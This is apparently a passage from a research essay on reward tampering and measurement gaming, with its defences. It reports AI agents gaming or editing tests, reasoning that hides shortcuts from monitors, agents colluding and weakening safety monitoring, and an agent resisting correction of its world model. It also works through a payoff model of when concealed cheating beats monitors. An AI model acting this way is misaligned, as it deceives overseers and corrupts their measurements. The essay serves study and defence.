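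Vaid counted three things as cheating: naming particular test inputs in the code, breaking the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, and modifying the test file. Only modifying the test file tampers with the measurement, while the other two game it. The published rates combine all three.

In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) ran 44 model versions from six families on 20 simple tasks, each under three levels of pressure. Each task had five tests, of which four were correct and one contradicted the instructions. In one task, the contradictory test required a palindrome checker to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Agents cheated in 1,700 of 2,640 runs. In 1,692 of these they wrote their program to give the wrong answer the test required, and in the other 8 they changed the test file.

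If Vaid's agents behaved similarly, nearly all of them were gaming the tests. But the boundary is sometimes blurred. Some programs in the study by Ozer and colleagues detected when the contradictory test was running and changed their behavior, much as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is taking shortcuts. That makes the reasoning a measurement downstream of the model's conduct. In October 2026, Google estimated what happens when a penalty for shortcuts also acts on this reasoning, by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

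During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

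The penalty seems to be why the model became terser about shortcuts. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That makes other explanations, such as the model growing used to shortcuts, less likely. The model need not have wanted to hide anything, because training reinforced reasoning that left out the penalized words. Vaid cites a related result by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who deliberately added a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimization, their agents kept cheating while writing reasoning that concealed it.

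### When penalties favour hidden violations

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) gives a simple mathematical account of why this can happen. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, but the agent loses that point if a monitor catches it. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K. Both kinds cost the agent k, and concealment costs a further c. The average payoffs are then

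open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k.

With the penalty, concealed cheating earns more than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K is greater than c. For example, the monitor might catch 90% of open cheats (d_O = 0.9) and 30% of concealed ones (d_K = 0.3), with k = 0.05 and c = 0.1. Without the penalty, open cheating earns 0.95 and concealed cheating earns 0.85, so the agent has no reason to hide its cheating. With the penalty, open cheating earns 0.05 and concealed cheating earns 0.55. If honest work on a task the agent can't solve earns nothing, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheats to make honesty a better choice than concealed cheating.

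Developers can instead repair the task so that cheating gains nothing even when nobody notices it. Concealed cheating then scores −0.15 in the same example. METR similarly recommends using a monitor to find exploits, then fixing the scoring function instead of punishing the model. This is possible only when developers know what the exploit is and can close it.

Harsher penalties do not reliably solve the problem either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems in which people sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. Systems that only appear aligned escape punishment, though keeping up the appearance puts them at some disadvantage. In the paper's numerical example, real compliance spreads fastest when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, openly disobedient systems do better, and above it, systems that only appear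 aligned do better. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumed parameters, so they don't show how strict a developer should be.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Some evidence now comes from systems in use. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki in June 2026, sharing answers to a task they were supposed to do separately. Clark considers this less serious than the incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that followed in July. In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. These incidents show that such behaviour also occurs outside artificial tests, but they come to light by chance or by disclosure, so we can't estimate how often it occurs by counting them.

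Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers rated how well each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and applied outside the experiment. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the event is. Reward hacking got the same grade based on two studies, with low base rates and no confirmation that it arises under natural conditions. No study scored highly on applying outside the experiment. The review is already dated on this point because it predates every 2026 result described here.

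### How common is it?

The known rates differ by a factor of more than 200, mostly because researchers counted different things on different tasks.

| Study | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on general software tasks | Any reward hacking | 0.7% |
| METR, o3 on AI research tasks | Any reward hacking | Roughly 30% |
| Vaid, agents working alone | Any cheating | 7% |
| Ozer and colleagues, 44 model versions | Any cheating | 64% |
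| Ozer and colleagues, 44 model versions | Changing the test file | 0.3% |
| Gomez, problems with defective tests | Editing the test file | 6.6% |

Only the last two rows isolate changes to the measurement itself, and some of Gomez's edits may have been proper repairs. In both studies the tests were faulty, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to interfere. METR's tasks could be done honestly, but each of its two methods for detecting reward hacking missed cases the other caught, so its figures are probably too low.

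Cheating rates also depend more on the model than on the situation. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, telling agents that failures would get them shut down made little difference, while the model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating. Versions released before July 2026 cheated in about three quarters of runs, and later ones in 45%. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of runs and its successor in the sample, Claude Opus 5, in 2%. GPT-6.1 Sol never cheated, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, cheated in 90% of runs.

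The fall is probably not due to better concealment, because the researchers' software ran the contradictory test on each finished program rather than relying on what the agent said. The earlier versions had understood the tasks, since in 99% of the runs with cheating the program passed all four correct tests. Developers may have trained the newer versions against this particular kind of cheating. These programming tasks can't show whether those versions would also avoid tampering with a less familiar measurement, such as a sensor or a human rater.

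## Do rewards computed from a simulator's state avoid the problem?

In the tomato world, the simulator stored the true number of watered tomatoes, so researchers could compare it with the number that looked watered. They kept the true number as a hidden check, but a designer can also use it as the reward. An agent then gains nothing by making dry tomatoes look watered.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, used this principle to build 25 simulations of physical work. The robot's policy normally gets only what a real robot would have, such as camera images and its own joint positions. The *verifier*, the program that computes the reward, reads the simulator's own variables, called the *privileged state*. These include the positions of objects, the forces between them and the volume of wine in a glass.

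### The two causal graphs

The table shows how an agent's first action can affect its reward in each design. As before, S is the task's state, Θ^O is the camera's condition, and O is the picture it takes.

| Route | Reward from a camera | Reward from the simulator's state |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2 | A_1 → S_2 → R_2 |
| Changing the camera | A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2 | A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 |

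In the right-hand column, the camera affects the reward only through what the agent sees and does next. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent's only reason to influence such an observation is to make it more informative. The agent may therefore have a reason to wipe the lens, but none to cover it. This removes reward-input tampering inside the simulated world.

One of Aggarwal and Welleck's tasks was to fillet a fish and put its frame in a separate pan. Claude Opus 5.5 put the whole uncut fish in that pan, expecting the verifier to check only for the frame. The verifier detected fillet meat there and gave no reward. In another task, GPT-6 Astra reported that the brake had stopped a forklift, but the forklift had reversed into a wall. A grader who relied on the report would have been wrong, but the forklift's position stored in the simulator was correct.

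### When the coded state is not the goal

Somebody still has to decide which of the simulator's variables count as success. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects cases from artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly breeds the designs with the highest scores. In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking. Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which sometimes produced motionless towers. Krcah then scored how far the lowest block rose from the ground, and got top-heavy poles that somersaulted.

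The simulator measured the chosen quantity correctly each time, so these creatures gamed the score without tampering. Verifiers can also contain mistakes. When Aggarwal and Welleck had AI agents audit their verifiers, the agents found one that scored an untouched shelf of goods higher than a partly scanned one, and another that didn't count football goals just inside the post.

### Errors in the simulated physics

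A simulator can also produce states that the real world never would. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic built up and pushed them through the water. In 1997, Feldt evolved controllers for a cable that brakes aircraft landing on a ship, with better scores for lower forces on the cable. The evolved controllers created forces too large for the computer to store, and it sometimes recorded them as zero. This comes close to input tampering, because the score depended on a number that no longer tracked the actual force in the simulation.

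Such errors are common. Aggarwal and Welleck asked an AI agent to break each simulation using only permitted robot actions, and it found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In one, pushing a football into the turf launched it at high speed. Another agent repaired these defects, but such an audit can only catch errors that the auditor happens to trigger.

### The computer underneath

The simulator and the verifier run on a real computer, which the agent's moves may affect. For example, a bug in Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code using only ordinary moves in the game, and that code could change the program that keeps the score.

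Lehman and colleagues describe a simpler case from a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player learned to open with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, so the evolved player won.

A designer can run the simulator on a separate server that accepts only robot commands. This blocks the easiest ways to tamper, but the commands may still trigger a bug. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

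### What changes on a real robot

A real kitchen has no list of exact object positions, so the reward has to come from instruments, a classifier trained on examples of success and failure, or a *vision-language model*, which takes both pictures and text. All of these fall in the left-hand column of the table.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot gripper that seemed to grasp an object by blocking the camera's view. People judged its attempts by eye, and OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. A program could have checked in the simulator whether the gripper's fingers were touching the object, but the simulator gave no protection because the reward came from people looking at a picture.

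Researchers increasingly use trained models as judges. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained one to decide from video frames whether a robot had completed its task. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2% for a familiar type of robot but 78.2% for unfamiliar laboratories and robots. The model in *GroundedDream* (2026) recognized 268 of 276 successes in a simulator. That figure does not measure how often the model accepts a failure, the error that a robot could learn to exploit.

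Accepting failed attempts as successes seems to be a common problem. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model accepted too many failed attempts when asked for a yes or no, and far fewer when an attempt passed only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed partly for such judgments, gave five out of five to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put the toy on. The model gave two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

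*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, of 27 automated judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best judges ranked whole attempts fairly well, but none reliably detected when a robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best balance of detections and false alarms, caught 24% of these moments. None could report that the camera had missed the decisive part of the scene, and many reported progress on views that showed nothing of the task.

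A popular test of such judges checks whether their scores rise over the course of a successful video. It doesn't reveal these weaknesses, because a program that bases its scores only on elapsed time passes perfectly.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A judge's mistakes matter more when a robot is trained on its scores. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used different rewards to train the same simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. One reward came from Robometer, a model that scores pictures of the attempt, and another from the simulator's record of whether the drawer was open. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm. "Wrong drawer" means that the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one.

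| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's state | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Anyone watching only the success rate would have thought training with Robometer was going well. Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and those are easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

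The mathematics of training explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose training rewards a high score but penalizes the policy for departing from its starting behaviour, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy then satisfies

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its kind, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. These figures are close to what happened.

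This also gives designers a test to run before training. They can score the starting policy's attempts and check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of the researchers' training studies, although the researchers made two of them afterwards.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction had not named to its original place in the simulator, and had Robometer score new pictures. The wrong-drawer rate then stayed at 16% in simulation and 11% on the real arm. But the fix depends on privileged state, so it works only while the robot trains in a simulator.

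Unlike the gripper, this robot did not tamper. The camera showed clearly which drawer was open, and Robometer misjudged the picture.

### Does training in simulation protect a robot later?

Many robots learn in simulation before they work with ordinary sensors. In *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025), a teacher policy learns with access to privileged state, and a student policy then learns from the teacher to act on ordinary sensing. Aggarwal and Welleck raised a camera-based policy's success on two tasks from 0% to 53% by training it on demonstrations from programs that could read the simulator's state. Policies like these have never been rewarded for fooling a camera, but they might be if their owners later fine-tuned them on rewards from real sensors.

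Nobody seems to have tested this directly. *CriticHack* comes closest, because its main starting policy had never trained on a learned reward, yet it opened the wrong drawer more often after 40 rounds of fine-tuning. But that policy had not trained on a simulator's reward either, the fine-tuning took place in simulation, and the result was gaming rather than tampering.

The formula suggests that a history without tampering may delay tampering but not prevent it. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a policy that never covers its lens will not start. But suppose a policy covers its lens by accident once in a million attempts, and that this raises the score from 0 to 1. Relative to an attempt that scores 0, the odds of covering the lens rise about sevenfold with β at 0.5, which leaves it very rare, and by a factor of about 500 million with β at 0.05. Luo and colleagues add that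 real fine-tuning creates new behaviour, which the formula leaves out.

### Proof checkers and code tests

In mathematics and programming, the work being judged may already be inside the computer, so a program can examine it without a camera. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned mathematics by continually interacting with a formal proving system, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* Such a system accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

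A proof checker reads the entire proof, and a valid proof covers every case. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Someone might mistakenly define a "secure" program so strictly that no program qualifies. A proof that every secure program keeps its data private would then be easy to write but worthless. The checker is also software and may have bugs.

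Code tests leave more unmeasured, because they run a program only on selected inputs and usually don't measure qualities such as readability. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass their tests. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether its output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

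In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. A program can interfere with a test because the test has to run it, whereas a proof checker only reads the text of a proof.

### Rewards from the environment

In 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from their own experience in the world. These agents would use *grounded rewards*, which they define as "signals that arise from the environment itself" (quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)). The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* gives examples including resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results. People can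 also provide grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent can't discover strategies that people fail to appreciate if people must approve its ideas in advance.

Grounded rewards may well avoid that limit, but most of them still come from sensors. A health assistant that earns reward for a low resting heart rate could help its user get fit. It could also persuade the user to wear the monitor only while asleep, or change the stored readings. The assistant could not tell from past rewards whether they depended on the user's actual heart rate or on the number in the log, the same ambiguity as with the box and the camera.

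Steven Byrnes replied to Silver and Sutton that their proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. An excerpt in *Reward Function Design* describes an agent that earns points for passing software tests and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. In the discussion under *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes expects developers to train away such flagrant cheating because they can easily detect it. A commenter there expects these fixes to work in every case developers try, then fail in more extreme ones. Byrnes worries instead about misconduct that goes undetected. If a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

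## Can an agent be made to value the world instead of its sensor readings?

In a simulation, a designer can look up whether the diamond is in the vault, but nobody can do that in a real building. The nearest substitute is the agent's own model of the world, which it uses to predict what each plan would do. A designer could have the agent score the predicted state of the world instead of the predicted sensor readings. The agent would still use its sensor readings, but only as evidence about that state.

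### Guards or a picture

Suppose the vault's agent can either post guards or put a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. Its model gives the diamond a 0.8 chance of surviving with guards and a 0.3 chance with the picture. The camera is right 90% of the time, so with guards it shows a diamond with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

With the picture, it does so with probability 0.99.

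| Plan | Camera shows a diamond | Diamond is in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Post guards | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Put up the picture | 0.99 | 0.30 |

Two agents can make the same predictions about a diamond and the sensor watching it, and differ only in what they maximize. An agent that maximizes the predicted sensor reading puts a picture of the diamond in front of the sensor, while one that maximizes the diamond's safety in its model of the world posts guards.

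The agent that values the diamond can't raise its score by arranging what it will see, as long as its model includes the effect of the picture. With guards, a good reading would raise its belief that the diamond is there to 0.72/0.74, or about 97%, and a bad one would lower it to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. Weighted by the chance of each reading, these average 0.8, which is where the agent started. If the picture hides the pedestal completely, the reading carries no information and the belief stays at 0.3. In general, for any plan a and observation O,

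E[P(G | O, a)] = P(G | a).

### From Dewey to belief-based rewards

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that is unsure which *utility function*, or rule for scoring outcomes, is correct. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this agent gives each candidate function a probability, which it updates from everything it has observed and done. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would hold in that future. The essay's example is a drone that can take a sandwich to its customer's home or workplace. The drone might phone first, because it would then go to the right address whatever the answer.

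The drone has no reward signal to fake, but it needs a sound rule for updating its estimate of what the customer wants. If the rule treated any address on the order form as the customer's wish, the drone could gain by entering the nearest address. Utility in this scheme is still a function of the agent's observations and actions, and Dewey called the approach "observation-utility maximization".

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, inserted a model between the observations and the utility. Hibbard was responding to the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then averages over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

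u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Hibbard compares this with caring about dogs that are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and values their well-being there. Watching a film changes what he sees, but not that belief.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable is set randomly to 0 or 1 every four steps. The agent earns 1 point whenever its previous action matches the variable, and it can overwrite its observation of the variable. If it leaves the observation alone, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 points per step. If it always overwrites the observation, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

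Hibbard acknowledges that these examples are not a general proof. In both, the agent keeps its observations accurate because it needs the information. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe, although it would still gain nothing by faking its observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that the utility has to depend on the whole history because the model depends on it too. For example, an agent that discovers today that yesterday's picture was fake should also revise yesterday's score.

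Everitt and colleagues develop the idea into *belief-based rewards*, where the reward function takes the agent's *belief state* as input. A belief state is the agent's summary of its history, such as "90% likely that the diamond is there". It can't contain more information than the history, but it is shorter and holds everything the agent uses to plan.

### Why the present model has to judge the future

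Suppose the agent can, as a third option, rewrite its model so that it is always certain the diamond is there, and then do nothing. The diamond survives with probability 0.3. If the agent scores this plan by what it would believe afterwards, the plan gets 1, more than the plan that uses guards. If it uses its present model, the plan gets 0.3. The agent therefore has to use its present model to evaluate every later moment of a plan.

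An agent that plans using beliefs about the world may still value only its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that such an agent can have an incentive to rewire its reward if doing so secures high reward from then on.

Using the present model creates a problem when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that both assign a 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2. One stores these probabilities as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second, even though the world had not changed. Either ordinary training or tampering could cause such a switch.

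Everitt and colleagues make two claims about the agent's model, which parallel those about its reward function:

- An agent that plans around future changes to its model may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model.
- An agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that it also doesn't treat later models as information about the world.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, as the reward function was assumed to be earlier. The model would not be private if the owner read the agent's beliefs to decide whether to switch it off.

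In practice, the agent in the first claim might resist training that would correct a mistake in its model of the camera, because it would pursue a different goal afterward. It could accept the corrected model if somebody updated the reward function to match, but that requires a way to translate the goal from one model to the other.

Hibbard proves a related result for an agent that can rewrite itself. The agent will keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement, discounts the future at a constant rate, and runs a program that the environment can neither read nor alter. Its model can still improve. The agent can't use its current model to recognize that another one predicts the future better, but it can check which fits the past better. Hibbard builds this check into the agent, so it never has to choose to learn.

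### Finding the diamond in a learned model

For any of this to work, the reward function has to locate the diamond in the agent's model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses why this is hard even for an agent with unlimited computing power. (An *ontology* is the set of things that make up the world according to a model.) The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or may know that but not know how the model represents them.

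AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its inputs. The designer knows what a program's output means, because it should match the data from the webcam, but doesn't know which of the program's internal variables, if any, count diamonds. Rewarding AIXI for predicted pictures of diamonds would again make it value its sensor readings instead of the diamonds themselves.

Suppose the designer allows only models made of atoms, as physicists understood them before they knew about nuclei. The agent can then measure diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But experiments in our universe show quantum effects, and the simplest allowed model that explains them is a gigantic computer, made of these atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains this computer, and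 would not care about diamonds in ours.

Hibbard proposes describing the goal with text, images or other data and letting an algorithm match the description to something in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. Hibbard accepts that this won't work in an arbitrary environment, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions. That seems reasonable for "a diamond-shaped object on the pedestal", but less convincing for "the original diamond", because a description made of photographs would fit a replica equally well.

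The agent could also ask its programmers what they meant. Arbital's objection is that the agent would first have to find the programmers in its model, and the definition it uses to find them could fail in the same way.

### When the model's concepts change

A successful match between a goal and an agent's model may not last, as de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc wanted to define goals over the world because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in it. But if the agent replaces its model, a goal defined in the old model's terms may have no meaning in the new one, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. This could happen before the agent discovers new physics, since, according to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much sooner.

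De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. A good translation should preserve predictions. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give an answer close to what the first model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings for a state and its translation. A program searches for the pair of translations, one in each direction, that minimizes the total mismatch.

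In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. It then learns the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

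This is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If its goal had been the third of the four positions, which looks the same as the second, the same translation would give the fourth of the five positions a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. It isn't obvious that the designer would have wanted this. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

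### The pointers problem

People's goals are also defined in terms of their own models of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees or other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They want these things to be real, not just to believe that they are. But some of what they infer may not exist, and Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

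An AI system that adopts a person's model of the world will make that model's mistakes. If the system uses a better model, that model may not contain the things the person values. The *pointers problem* is to determine what the variables in the person's model correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" should mean.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a partial answer. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. In each explanation, the observations are independent once the hidden variables are known. Alice's variables are *natural* if each observation alone also reveals their values. For example, two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium each reveal its temperature, and once the temperature is known, their other details are unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell prove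 that if Alice's variables are natural, Bob's must determine them, and that only natural variables have this guarantee.

This helps to explain why people and machines might share ordinary concepts such as temperature. The vault's diamond is a harder case. If half of all vaults contain their diamond, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given vault does, and a camera that is right 90% of the time still leaves about 0.47 bits. The theorems allow for small errors, but this one is large. A good replica makes it larger, because the observations then give even less information about whether the original is there, so the guarantee is weakest when someone has faked the evidence.

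### What no sensor will reveal

A model trained only to predict sensor readings may never learn to distinguish the diamond from a replica. If the replica looks and weighs the same and nobody ever tests it, a model that treats the two as one thing will predict just as well as one that separates them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a belief state needs to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

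The rocks-and-diamonds grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear its lens later. To predict what the agent will see once the lens is clear, a model has to keep track of the real diamonds.

A reward function can also withhold reward until it is clear that the task is done. The agent then has a reason to produce evidence, perhaps by having a jeweller test the diamond. This doesn't help if no available test could distinguish success from failure. Some research on world models assumes this difficulty away. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), for example, assumes that an agent can always recover the true state from a single observation, which would be false if a photograph covered the camera lens.

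### Exploiting the reward rule or the model

Even if the model represents the diamond correctly, the reward function may misread the agent's belief state. A rule developed on ordinary vaults might reward any belief that the diamond is locked up safely, including the belief that it is locked in the burglar's safe. The agent could then game the rule by bringing about such situations, without holding a false belief or interfering with any sensor. Everitt and colleagues reply that if an agent has no reason to tamper with its model, its beliefs stay stably related to the world, so people can at least in principle learn to read them correctly.

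Mistakes in the model can also lead the agent to tamper with the sensor. Suppose the model wrongly gives the diamond a 0.85 chance of surviving with the picture, perhaps because it overestimates how well a picture deters burglars. The agent would then choose the picture over the guards, even though it places no value on the reading.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies such errors in general. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in reality and J′(π) its value according to the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

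J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

The paper proves that, for sufficiently large sets of policies, this is unavoidable unless the model ranks all the policies correctly, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same value. The result doesn't establish how much an agent would lose, or whether it would find the misleading pair. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while satisfying a weaker safety condition. An agent that values the world therefore still has to limit its planning or improve its model.

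### Planning with learned world models

Robots now plan with learned models in ways that resemble the proposal. Many use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, in which an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers called *features*, and a predictor estimates how an action would change them. *H-JEPA* (2026) notes that such models don't need a reward model, or a decoder to turn the features back into images.

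*RoboJEPA* (2026) gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The robot predicts the features that many sequences of actions would lead to, carries out the first action of the sequence that comes closest to the picture's features, and plans again. An earlier model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from over a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data, and could then control a robot arm this way without further training. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) refines the comparison by training the features so that the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other.

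These robots don't yet value the world in Hibbard's sense, because their goal is still to make the compressed features of the camera's view match those of a goal image. Holding a print of that image in front of the lens would produce almost the right features, whatever was behind the print. A robot would choose this plan only if its model predicted the effect, and its training data probably contain few examples of robots doing this. That protection may weaken as the models learn more about the world.

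Some designs tie the model more closely to the physical state. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) points out that a model trained only to predict its own features can succeed trivially by giving every image the same features. Its method therefore also trains the features to agree with measured physical states. This may help the model represent where objects really are, but the encoder still works from observations, which a printed image could falsify.

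*Agent-BRACE* (2026) comes close to giving an agent a separate belief state. It splits a language-model agent into a part that writes down beliefs, each with a degree of certainty, and a part that acts. The first part earns some of its reward for beliefs that match the true state of the environment, so its training needs access to that state. The acting part's reward still comes from the environment, not from the beliefs. There seems to be no published test in which a large learned model supplies the beliefs, a reward function scores them, and the agent can cover its own lens.

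## Can a capable optimizer fake every sensor consistently?

Designers who can't yet reward an agent for the state of the world have to judge it by sensor readings, and the obvious way to make the sensors harder to fool is to add more. The vault could have a camera, a scale under the diamond, a probe that tests how well the diamond conducts heat, and a light beam that bends as it passes through the stone. The agent would earn its reward only if all four indicated a diamond.

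### How much do extra sensors help?

If the agent has a 70% chance of faking each of four sensors, independently of the others, it has a 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% chance of faking all four.

Now suppose all the readings pass through one computer, which the agent has a 50% chance of taking over. If that fails, it can still try the sensors one by one, with a 24% chance of success. Its overall chance of success rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.62.

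| Number of sensors | All faked, independent sensors | All faked, shared computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 4 | 24% | 62% |
| 10 | 3% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 50% |

No number of extra sensors can bring the last column below 50%. With four sensors, securing the computer helps more than adding another sixteen.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats several components that were supposed to back each other up. Sensors often share a power supply, a network, a clock, software or a maintenance crew. Cameras may also view the same scene, so a good glass replica can fool all of them, however many there are. Cheating on Chicago's four tests was also not independent, so multiplying separate probabilities would have been misleading there as well.

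The stored record is another shared weak point. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* notes that if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a data centre, AI systems that seized control could erase any evidence the sensors had recorded.

### What failed tampering leaves behind

Redundancy also helps reveal failed tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., Redwood Research, 2023) considers an AI system that hacks one of two cameras, so their footage conflicts. If the system hacks both but the fake footage is unconvincing, that is also evidence of tampering. In an honest failure, where the guards do their best but burglars still steal the diamond, the sensors all show that it is gone.

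When an optimizer tries to fake four independent sensors, the sensors disagree 75% of the time. In less than 1% of cases, every fake fails and the sensors agree on the truth. A single camera can provide similar evidence because a video contains many details that have to be consistent with each other.

This argument depends on accurate sensors. If each is right only 90% of the time, four untouched sensors in an empty vault will disagree in 34% of cases, and attempted tampering only about doubles that, to 71%. Software tests have a similar weakness because, as Roger and colleagues point out, an honest but faulty program may pass some tests and fail others.

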